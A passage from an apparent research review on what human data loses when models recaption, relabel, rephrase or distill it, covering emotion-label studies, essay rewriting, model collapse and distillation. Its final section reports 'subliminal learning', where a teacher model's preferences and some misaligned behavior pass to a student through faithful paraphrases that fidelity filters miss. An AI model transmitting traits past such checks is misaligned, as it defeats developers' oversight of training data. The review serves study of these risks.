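Museum texts offer another way to look for lost information. Curators didn't make the objects they describe, but they write from records that a photograph doesn't contain. *Polytropos* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared museum texts with descriptions by five vision-language models. It used 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, 230 of which had museum texts.

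The models had help that ordinary recaptioning prompts don't include. They received catalogue data along with the photographs, and instructions to write like a curator, to interpret as well as describe, and to include at least one element specific to the object.

In one test, a language model read each text and reported whether it recognized the particular object rather than just its general type. It claimed to recognize the object from 32.61 percent of the museum texts and from 7.83 to 13.04 percent of the model texts, depending on which model had written them. Jiang and colleagues checked these claims against the catalogues and could confirm a correct identification for only 9.57 percent of the museum texts and 4.35 to 7.39 percent of the model texts. Of the 75 claims based on museum texts, 22 were correct, 13 failed the check, and 40 were too vague to verify.

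The museum's lead therefore shrinks from at least 2.5 times to between 1.3 and 2.2 times. Part of that remaining lead may not be real, because museum texts are on the public web and the model may have memorized their wording in training. The result suggests that model descriptions lose specific details, but it doesn't show how large the loss is.

In a second test, an image generator drew the object from each description alone, and another model named the culture the object came from. Jiang and colleagues compared this answer with the same model's answer for the original photograph. On this measure, the museum curators' texts did no better than the AI models' texts. For the 230 shared objects, the curators' texts lost a culture that the photograph had revealed in 11.74 percent of cases, and the AI models' texts lost it in 9.13 to 11.74 percent.

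Four of the five models added the correct culture slightly more often than the curators did, at up to 15.22 percent compared with the curators' 10.87 percent. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that model descriptions push an object toward what is typical of its culture. They may be right, but on these 230 objects the net change from the photographs was small enough to be due to chance for every model and for the curators.

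The test also captures only part of what curators know. A picture can show the shape of a vase, but not who commissioned it or how it left the country. If a curator devotes three sentences to this history, the generator has less to draw from, and the text may score worse even though it tells the reader more.

Individual cases reveal more than the averages. According to the account that came with one set of Chinese stone panels, the patterns in the rock were natural, and someone had noticed, selected and mounted them. A model described the panels as "executed in ink on stone" and placed them in the tradition of scholar painting. If the account is correct, the description kept the Chinese origin but replaced the central human act, choosing a stone, with the more common act of painting one. In another case, a model described the visible yellow on a Japanese print as gold. Jiang and colleagues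 picked these examples by hand, so the examples show how a description can present a particular object as a typical one, but not how often this happens.

### Names survive better than reasons

When a captioner is given the alt-text, it tends to keep the names and drop the reason the text was written. This happens even in examples that developers publish to show that their methods work. The first two rows below come from *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, whose captioner received the alt-text and page title. The third comes from Aubin and colleagues, and the last is the iguana example from Altogether.

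| Original text | What the new caption kept | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A "new glass pavilion" opens a property to the Franschhoek valley | The pavilion, the glass, the valley | That the pavilion is new |
| "Round trip: VCA Stadium in the Heart of Nagpur City" | The stadium and the city | The trip |
| "A typical plant body contains three basic organs", numbered 31.3 | A plant with roots, stems and leaves | The lesson, and its place in a textbook |
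| "common iguana, 06/01/2004" | The iguana | The date |

The pavilion's owner presumably posted the picture because the pavilion was new. The new caption calls it "modern", which describes its style and would still be true in ten years. In the second row, the new caption replaces a traveler's record of an outing with a description of colored seats and advertising banners.

An image's purpose sometimes survives recaptioning by luck, as it did with the plant diagram. Of the four captioners, Florence-2-Large produced a caption mentioning that the "poster" also contained text with further information about the plant's anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite copied out the whole sentence, because it was printed at the top of the picture, and described it as setting the context for the diagram. Some other images also make their purpose fairly obvious, such as a shoe on a plain white background with a price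 beside it, but family photographs seldom do.

Some of the purposes behind alt-text aren't worth preserving. The alt-text for the Ducati ended with "photos and specifications", which looks like an attempt to attract search engines. Other alt-texts are hardly language, like "bigtimerush nyc 007", which *Learning Visual Composition* quotes as an example of unnatural text. The paper counts it as an improvement that the new captions are far more predictable to a language model, and for training a model to connect words with images, it probably is. But "bigtimerush nyc 007" seems to identify a pop group, a city and the seventh picture in someone's series. A caption about a crowd and a lit stage would be more predictable partly because it left out all three.

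The choice of language can remove a poster's point of view in the same way. Aubin and colleagues left out the non-English part of LAION, a large web collection, arguing that translation covers other languages more reliably than noisy alt-text does. Translating a recaption into Japanese would produce a fluent description of the image, but it would include what a Japanese poster had thought worth mentioning only if the English recaption happened to include it too.

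Nearly all the experiments on recaptioning test factual accuracy, such as whether a model can name a bird or draw the right number of objects. A caption could pass all of these tests without conveying why someone posted the picture or what they felt.

Kreiss and colleagues came closest to testing purpose. They trained models to write either descriptions or captions for the same Wikipedia images, then ran an experiment with human readers. The two kinds of text served different purposes whether people or models had written them, and a system trained to produce one was inadequate for the other. Both kinds of model also improved when they received some of the text around the image. The surrounding page evidently contains information about a text's purpose that is missing from the pixels, and most image datasets do not include it.

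## Does a model's label capture what the author felt?

To check whether a label matches what a writer felt, a researcher has to ask the writer. Most emotion datasets instead contain labels from annotators who don't know the writer and infer the emotion from the text, so a model that scores well on them has learned to agree with the annotators. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected writers' own answers and compared labels from other people and from models with them.

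### Asking the authors

Li and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded screenshots of 729 posts they had written in the past year. For each post, the author selected every emotion it expressed from a list of 27, or chose "neutral". Six hired annotators labeled the same screenshot from the same list. Three of them shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five 2024-generation models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labeled the posts. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and scored it against the author's labels.

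F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with the author's labels as the reference. The scores below are macro averages, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. The last column shows the same comparison with the 28 categories merged into seven broad groups, such as joy and anger.

| Who labeled the post | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
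| Annotators like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Other annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The models beat the hired annotators. Their lead over the annotators who resembled the author came entirely from recall, because the models selected more emotions per post and so found more of the right ones. The models also almost never judged that a post expressed no emotion. Authors marked 6.3 percent of posts (about 46) as neutral, while the models' majority marked only one.

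The voting rule probably widened the gap. An emotion needed two votes out of three to count, so when annotators noticed different things in a post, the vote discarded their labels. Models tend to make the same choices as one another, so a vote discards fewer of theirs.

Annotators who resembled the author matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. In Marta's case, a developer would most want to get grief and sadness right, but social media posts tend to be cheerful, so the result for grief may be based on few examples. Human annotators and models all did badly on relief, realization and neutral. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race improved their scores by a statistically significant but practically negligible amount.

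Li and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, for both people and models.

Strangers did well when the text named the feeling, with words like "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the author had labeled with love, excitement and optimism. Many other failures were Reddit replies shown without the surrounding conversation. A developer could fix some of those by giving the relabeler the whole thread, but the thread would not show how much Toki's owner loves him.

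Agreement between annotators, the usual check on label quality, would not reveal a mismatch between a label and what the author felt. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which presents a set of customer-service chats with emotion labels, describes an experiment by Troiano and colleagues in which people wrote about events that had caused them a particular emotion. Readers agreed more with each other than with the writer about how the writer had judged the event.

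### How good are the author labels?

An F1 of 0.40 would be less meaningful if authors labeled their own posts unreliably. Two of the researchers reviewed every post, with a third settling disagreements, and flagged 9.2 percent of the author labels as having no reasonable basis in the content. They kept these labels because nobody else can verify what an author felt. Some may be careless mistakes, and others may reflect feelings the author didn't express in the post.

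Authors labeled each of their posts only once, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed with themselves a week later. That rate would be the realistic ceiling for anyone else's agreement with them. Authors also reported which emotions the post expressed, which is not quite the same as what they felt while writing it.

Self-ratings are imperfect too. *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales* describes an experiment that induced different moods in randomly assigned participants. A classifier using the participants' descriptions of how they felt identified the assigned mood more accurately than their rating-scale answers did. A model's label based on a person's own words can therefore sometimes capture their mood better than the person's own rating.

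How much is lost depends on whose label the model replaces. On average, the models guessed the authors' answers at least as well as the hired annotators did, so replacing an annotator's label may lose nothing about the author's feeling, provided somebody checks for missing neutral posts. Replacing the author's own label loses much more. Averaged across emotions, using the models' vote would remove half of what authors had reported, and about six in ten labels in the new dataset would be ones the author hadn't chosen. Noise in the authors' own labels accounts for some of that difference, but there would have to be a great deal of it to explain the whole difference.

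### Would newer models do better?

The models in that study are about two years old, but a lack of general skill with emotions probably wasn't what held them back. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models from roughly the same period. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in the original studies. A test item has to contain the information needed to answer it, but a post about a dove need not contain enough for a reader to tell what its author felt.

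A 2026 competition tested how well models could predict writers' own ratings of their feelings. Service-industry workers in the United States answered "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of words, then rated their valence (how pleasant they felt) and arousal (how activated they felt). Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues came first overall by prompting GPT-5 (*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, 2026). Its predictions correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, compared with 0.557 and 0.299 for a simple baseline.

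These figures aren't comparable with Li and colleagues' F1 scores. The task was also easier, because the writers were describing their feelings on request and the best system relied on prompts that included examples with authors' own ratings. The strong arousal result came largely from writers who had already appeared in the training data, probably because GPT-5 was given more of their earlier ratings.

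Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, built a harder test from about 33,700 Reddit posts. They hid the word an author had used for their own emotion and asked 14 models, including GPT-4o, to supply it from the rest of the post. In one post, someone who had just won a film role was afraid because the director didn't know they had no acting experience. Models seldom found the exact word among the 251 in the collection, though some got the basic emotion behind it. Exact matching is strict, since "scared" would count as wrong for "afraid". But the failures also suggest that a single word can convey much about an author's feeling that is hard to recover from the rest of the post.

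In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models on 273 monologues of about two minutes each, whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterward. They measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which resembles a correlation but also penalizes ratings that are consistently too high or too low. For valence (how positive or negative a feeling is), the average of the hired listeners' ratings scored 0.35 against the speakers' own. An open language model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 0.34 from transcripts alone, without the speakers' voices. Again, the model matched the speakers' ratings almost as well as the hired listeners did, but neither matched them closely.

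The results were worse for activation, another name for arousal. An audio model scored 0.48 against the observers' ratings but 0.03 against the speakers' own. It had learned to predict how excited someone sounds to a listener, which had almost no relation to how excited these speakers felt.

Observers agreed much better with the speakers in a second dataset, at 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for activation. Those speakers were actors who rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which put them partly in the position of an audience. The writers in Li and colleagues' study also judged their posts later, so that study may overstate how well strangers read what a writer felt at the time.

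Models did much better on some monologues than others. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B rate how personally significant each monologue was to its speaker, from 1 to 5. Its valence predictions scored 0.8 at the highest level and close to zero at the two lowest. This is encouraging, since feelings about important matters are most worth getting right. But the same model produced both the ratings and the predictions, and it may have rated a monologue as significant partly because the speaker's feelings were obvious from the words.

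### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Disagreement between author and reader is easy to count for sarcasm, because the author either meant it or didn't. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones from their own accounts. The users also had to explain the sarcasm and rewrite the sarcastic tweet to say the same thing plainly. Three annotators then labeled each tweet in the test set by majority vote.

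| | Annotators: sarcastic | Annotators: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The annotators missed 30 percent of the sarcasm that authors intended. Of the tweets they did call sarcastic, 45 percent were sincere. They agreed with the author on 83 percent of tweets, which sounds respectable until one notices that answering "not sarcastic" every time would have scored 81 percent. Kappa corrects for this and works out at 0.51. That is higher than the agreement between any two annotators, which was 0.36 to 0.39, so authors are not always the odd ones out. (A majority verdict is steadier than one person's, which accounts for some of the difference.)

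In one tweet, someone thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. They explained that the writer had accused them, in front of a large audience, of lying about having a flight to catch. Without that explanation, the tweet reads as a compliment, and a model that relabeled it as gratitude would have reversed its meaning.

Annotators had disagreed with authors in earlier data too. Oprea and Magdy re-examined an older dataset whose creators had removed tags such as #sarcasm from tweets before annotators saw them. Of 831 tweets that had carried such a tag, the annotators labeled 58 percent as not sarcastic. Some of those tags may only have named the topic, as in a complaint about sarcasm, but most probably did not.

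An author's other writing can supply some of the missing context. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), by the same two researchers, found that a user's past tweets helped to predict whether the user had tagged a tweet as sarcastic, but not whether annotators would see it as sarcastic. A relabeler with access to an author's history might therefore recover intentions that aren't clear from a single post, although most training sets store posts without that history.

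### Predicting what a viewer will feel

Some tests of emotion in images measure how viewers react. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on three collections of pictures that psychologists use to evoke emotions. Between 39 and 70 people had rated each picture. Model ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the collection. The correlation was weaker for arousal, at around 0.5, and the models tended to overestimate how strongly people would react. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, were better than their predecessors at naming the emotion that viewers rated highest.

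These scores are much higher than those for inferring what authors felt, and a good part of the difference comes from what the models were predicting. The average reaction to a picture, like the share of women who find a comment toxic, involves no private information, and averaging removes individual quirks. When Nowicki and colleagues instead described a particular viewer's age, sex, country and current mood to two of the models, accuracy changed only slightly and inconsistently.

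Most people would feel mild pleasure at a photograph of a basset hound by a door. A model that labels the picture "contentment" might predict viewers' reactions accurately and still be wrong about what Marta, who posted it, felt.

### Did paid captions contain much feeling?

Many of the human captions in image datasets came from paid workers, who may have put little feeling into them for a relabeler to remove. In *Evaluating authenticity and quality of image captions via sentiment and semantic analyses*, Krotov, Tebo and colleagues (2024) ran a sentiment classifier on the human captions in MS-COCO, whose instructions to workers neither encouraged nor ruled out sentiment. About 6 percent of these captions had strongly positive or negative sentiment, compared with about 1.5 percent of captions from BLIP, a model trained on the same collection. The sentiment of BLIP's captions did not correlate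 with that of the human captions for the same images.

The model removed most of the sentiment, but the original captions had little to begin with. Sentiment in a caption also isn't necessarily the writer's own feeling, since a worker paid a few cents to write "a happy dog" is describing the dog.

Mathews, Xie and He (2015) wanted captions with more emotion for *SentiCap*, so they paid workers to rewrite MS-COCO captions using positive or negative phrases from a list. A dog resting on a computer became a "beautiful dog". They specified the viewpoint of someone "who does not know the back story outside of the photo". Workers wrote both positive and negative captions for the same pictures, and three raters judged whether the sentiment suited the image. The raters unanimously accepted 94 percent of the positive captions and 82 percent of the negative ones. For most of these pictures either feeling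 was plausible, and the image could not have shown which one the photographer had.

Replacing captions like these with a model's removes very little feeling, because the people who wrote them had no connection to the scene. Alt-text often comes from people who know the story behind the image, so the 6 percent figure for MS-COCO is a poor guide to how much feeling recaptioning removes from the web.

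## What changes when a model rewrites or replaces a person's text?

A model that rewrites an essay could in principle keep everything the author put into it, unlike a captioner that is given only the photograph. The best evidence on what such a model keeps comes from studies of writing assistance, in which a model revises a person's draft. None of these studies trained a new model on the revised text, so applying their results to training data is an inference.

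### Revising an essay

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, three small commercial models. The students' second drafts show how people responded to the same comments.

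To compare the revisions, the researchers turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way, in many different directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, in nearly the same direction, and into a region that contained no human essays. This happened even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

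Mixed instructions probably don't explain the shifts. The grammar prompt came with the expert's comments on claims and evidence, but the shifts were larger without those comments. The two-dimensional plots make the models' pattern somewhat more prominent, because they show the directions in which the essays differ most, and a shift shared by hundreds of revisions is bound to be one of those.

The models also changed the drafts' vocabulary more than students did. On a measure based on word counts, where 0 means no change from the draft, students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's revisions, the lightest of the three models', averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7.

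One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's comparison and no longer fits the conclusion, which is still that America is not ready. The edit also deleted "perhaps" and added a hope that the country would one day enjoy the cars' advantages.

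### Handing over the writing

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 people, chosen at random, access to a chatbot, and 27 of those used it to write a large part of the essay. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among these heavy users than among the 45 people without access. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs.

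The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let a chatbot write for them, in which case some of the neutrality in their essays reflected their own views. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their real opinions, but this follows only if those users had opinions like those of the control group.

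In the same study, Abdulhai and colleagues examined what happens when a model's text replaces a person's entirely. They used peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, where a detection tool had classified 21 percent of reviews as model-written. They selected about 9,000 papers that had one fully human review and one fully model-written review. The human reviews were 58 percent more likely to criticize a paper's clarity, while the model reviews were 136 percent more likely to comment on reproducibility. The model reviews also averaged slightly higher scores, 4.43 against 4.13. (The paper's abstract calls this difference a full point, but its own figures show 0.3.) Because each pair of reviews covered the same paper, differences between papers can't explain these results, although reviewers who used a model to write their reviews may have had different priorities to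 begin with.

### Emotional words and emotion

The models' essay revisions contained more emotional language than the drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words that a standard lexicon associates with particular emotions or with positive or negative sentiment. The students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5 percent. When the prompt asked for a general revision, the models increased positive words by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent. The paper's introduction calls this roughly a doubling, which overstates it, but the increase is much larger than in the students' revisions.

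Counting emotional words with a word list is different from measuring emotion. An essay that mentions "fatal" accidents and "safe" streets scores as both negative and positive even if its author is indifferent. The grief in Marta's caption depends on "still", a word with no emotional association of its own. A model might rewrite the caption as "Otis, a loyal and loving beagle, waits faithfully by the door each evening", which adds positive words and removes the grief.

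The increase in emotional words therefore shows only that the models changed the essays' emotional tone in a way the students hadn't. Nobody asked the students about their feelings, so we can't tell from the study which version came closer to what they felt.

### Rewriting personal stories

Students' argumentative essays about self-driving cars may not have been very personal. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) instead used 300 first-person stories from sources such as Reddit, oral histories and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts. The first was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the second was simply to rewrite it, and the third was to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

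van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, and under the first prompt all three models changed every one of them in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31 percent and first-person pronouns by 9 percent, while commas rose by 67 percent. The share of stories with at least one dash went from 26 to 72 percent. Asking for a rewrite instead of an improvement made almost no difference.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32 percent, from 1.11 standard deviations to 0.76. The request limited what the models added more than what they removed. It cut the increase in emotional words by about 55 percent, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 percent.

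Emotional words rose by 14 percent under the first prompt, but much of that may be a side effect of removing other words. The share of function words, such as "the", "of" and "I", fell by 8.4 percent after rewriting. If they were originally about half of all words, the share of all other words grew by about 8 percent, which could account for more than half of the rise in emotional words.

Some changes affected how people explained themselves. Words such as "because" and "therefore" became less common, and hindsight phrases such as "looking back" became more common. Both shifts persisted when the prompt asked the model to keep the author's voice. A text can convey a cause without the word "because", so the count may exaggerate the loss. Still, anyone who wants to learn why people did something loses more when a reason disappears than when a contraction does.

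A rewrite can also invent claims about what the author felt. One author described messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy and then feeling "the purest form of happiness". Claude's voice-preserving version described the feeling as "Not proud, not accomplished" but quietly happy. The author hadn't mentioned pride, and may well have felt some. A system trained on the rewrite would learn a claim about the author's feelings that came entirely from the model.

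van Nuenen then tested whether a computer could match each rewrite to its original among the 300 stories, using only features of style. It succeeded for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, where guessing would succeed 0.3 percent of the time. A reader could match most of them easily from the events in the story. The study also had no human editors for comparison, so a thorough human edit might have hidden the authors' styles too.

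van Nuenen and Abdulhai and colleagues disagree about whether the meaning changed. Both used a version of the same embedding model. Abdulhai and colleagues saw large changes in meaning, whereas van Nuenen found similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between originals and rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, and concluded that the content had mostly survived. The difference comes largely from what each compared the rewrites with. A rewritten story is much closer to its original than to a random story, and a model's revision can still be much further from a draft than the author's own revision would be. Neither result rules out the loss of a single important word, because one "perhaps" barely affects the embedding of a whole essay.

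### Traces of a first language

Writers also reveal things they never state, such as their first language. A native Japanese speaker may use English articles differently from a native German speaker, even in polished academic prose. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two language models to identify authors' first languages from research abstracts, then tested whether the models could still do so after another model had rewritten the text. The test set had 1,200 abstracts in eight groups, with American and British English counted separately.

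For abstracts from 2015 or earlier, the two classifiers had F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.72. After rewriting, the scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, depending on the classifier and the rewriter. These lower scores are averages over three prompts that ranged from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency.

After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, one classifier recognized only 11 percent of the British ones, down from 56 percent, and labeled far more abstracts from other groups as American or Korean. The classifiers had been trained on text that models hadn't rewritten, so the unfamiliar style may have caused these errors. A classifier trained on rewritten abstracts might find traces that this one missed, so the drop shows how much harder the traces became to use but may overstate how much was lost. The labels are also estimates based on each author's name and the country of their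 institution.

Language models didn't start this trend. On abstracts that hadn't been rewritten for an experiment, one classifier's score fell from 0.73 for those from 2015 or earlier to 0.64 for 2016–2022 and 0.62 for 2023–2025. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and it coincided with the spread of neural machine translation.

### Rephrased web text

Language models now learn from rewritten web pages at very large scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of high-quality web text relative to what developers wanted. In 2024, a method called WRAP prompted a model to rephrase existing pages, and later projects built on the idea. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. The largest Arcee model drew its training data from a mix of 20 trillion tokens. If all the rephrased text went into that mix,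 it made up about a third of the total.

The writing studies are only a rough guide to what rephrased web pages may have lost. Some rephrasing prompts ask for the style of Wikipedia, and the writing assistants moved essays roughly toward that style even without such an instruction. Rephrased pages therefore probably lose at least as much of their authors' style as the essays did. But many web pages are product listings or collections of facts, with little personal style to lose.

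Developers check whether rephrased text is faithful to the original, mostly by comparing facts. *RePro* (2025) includes a page with five facts about Gallipoli. One earlier rephrasing method added the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and another, WRAP, also added material that wasn't on the page. *RePro*'s own method, which rewards faithfulness during training, removed advertisements but kept the page's content and structure.

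The size of the problem depends heavily on the model that does the rephrasing. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) had a one-billion-parameter model turn 1,000 documents into questions and answers. Only 34.8 percent of the results were on topic and correct according to the source document. After the model was trained with a reward for faithfulness, the figure rose to 96.1 percent. A larger model would presumably score much higher before such training.

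A rewrite that dropped "still" from Marta's caption could pass a test like this. The tests developers use to choose a rephrasing method wouldn't reveal the omission either. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, for example, compared methods by training models on the rephrased text and testing their factual knowledge, reading comprehension and reasoning.

### What happens to rare text?

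A different risk arises when successive models learn from text that earlier models generated. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the resulting decline, in which rare content disappears first, "model collapse".

This can happen even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose a phrase has probability *q* and each new dataset contains *M* phrases. The chance that the phrase doesn't appear at all is

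$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-qM}$$

Suppose a phrase, such as an unusual way of expressing grief, is expected to appear once per dataset. The chance of losing it in the first round is 37 percent. The next model's training data then doesn't contain the phrase, so the model can't produce it and the loss is permanent. If each round samples only from the previous one, the chance that the phrase has disappeared rises to about 73 percent after five rounds and 84 percent after ten. Common phrases usually last much longer.

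Shumailov and colleagues tested a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Each generation trained on the previous generation's continuations of the original passages. Over the generations, the models produced more text that was likely under the first model, but also some strange errors that the first model would never have made. When each round kept a random 10 percent of the original data, performance declined only slightly. The experiment generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so that choice probably caused some of the shift toward likely text.

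Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new data to the old. With replacement, language models got worse every round. With accumulation, they stayed as good or improved. The researchers also proved a version of this for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to data. Under replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under accumulation, the newest data are an ever smaller part of the whole, and round *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much:

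$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After ten rounds, replacement has accumulated ten units of error and accumulation about 1.55.

In an experiment with images of faces, keeping the original data preserved broad differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories still disappeared from the generated faces. The language experiments can't show what happens to human writing, because their "real" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

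Later work mostly supports mixing natural and synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that this reduces collapse in many types of statistical model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions wrongly assume developers throw away all earlier data, but they consider the loss of rare content a real threat. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so their review isn't an independent assessment of it.

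Rephrasing is less prone to this kind of collapse than free generation because the model starts from a human document each time. If a rare fact is in that document, its survival doesn't depend on the model happening to generate it unprompted. A rare style is less protected, since rephrasing is meant to change the wording. Recaptioning and rephrasing can also cause the loss in a single round if the developer discards the originals.

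### Learning from a teacher's answers

In distillation, the student model may train on no human-written answers. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that strong models now write better training answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Distillation datasets have grown from about 10 million training tokens in Alpaca (2023) to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025).

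A teacher can sometimes provide more information than a single human answer does. Imagine that a chatbot is about to answer Marta's question, and that the teacher gives a 70 percent probability to a gentle opening and 30 percent to a blunt one. A training set with one answer per question, called a hard label, includes only one of these. Distillation in its original sense uses the teacher's probabilities, called soft labels, and the student learns to match them by minimizing the cross-entropy

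$$H(q,p) = -\sum_k q(k)\log p(k)$$

where *q(k)* is the teacher's probability for option *k* and *p(k)* is the student's. The minimum is where the two match, at 70 and 30 percent.

Much distillation loses this advantage. Lambert describes a 2016 method that trains the student on one highly probable answer from the teacher, because adding up every possible answer would take too long. The student would then see the gentle opening every time and could learn to always use it. Drawing many answers at random from the teacher would restore the 30 percent on average.

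Methods in which the teacher grades the student's own writing often minimize the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the same two sets of probabilities but averages over what the student writes. A student that never used the blunt opening would have an infinite penalty under the ordinary version, but a penalty of log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.5 bits, under the reverse version. Matching the teacher exactly minimizes both versions, but when the student can't do that, the reverse version penalizes it less for dropping the minority answer.

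Even accurate soft labels wouldn't show which opening Marta herself wants. If the teacher's training had pushed it toward gentle replies, it might assign the blunt opening a probability of only 5 percent, and the student would learn that probability instead of the accurate one.

### Traits that pass through paraphrases

A rewrite can carry information about the model that wrote it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from teacher-generated data unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than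 before. Misaligned behavior also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

Gisler and colleagues tried this with paraphrases, which makes their study the closest to relabeling. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model rejected any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or lower on a fidelity scale from 0 to 1. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

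A student trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases showed a 19.1 percentage point rise in preference for dolphins compared with a student trained on an ordinary model's paraphrases. The rise was 11.1 points for eagles, about 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Even when the original sentences insulted dolphins, the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases raised the preference by 18.1 points. A filter that compares the meaning of each rewrite with its source can't catch this, because each rewrite is faithful.

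*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps to explain why this happens and when it doesn't. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that telling the teacher to love an animal, such as dolphins, acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. This slightly changes everything the teacher writes. A student built from the same model can best imitate that output by acquiring a similar vector, and the love of dolphins comes with it. The same vector would have a different effect in a different model, which explains why the trait usually doesn't transfer between models.

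Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found further limits on subliminal learning. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original unchanged. In their experiments with open models, the effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model that had learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 13 percent when the prompt was empty. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, the type that LoRA uses.

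This makes the effect unlikely to matter much for rephrased web text, where developers train all of a new model's weights and the rephraser is usually a different model. It matters more when a developer fine-tunes a model on human data that the same model rewrote. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public, so their result doesn't show whether full training would have prevented the transfer. Their teacher model also had explicit instructions to love an animal. A production rewriter has no such instructions, but it has tendencies from its own training, and nobody has measured how much a student model picks those up from ordinary rewrites.

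## What do AI preference labels value differently from people?

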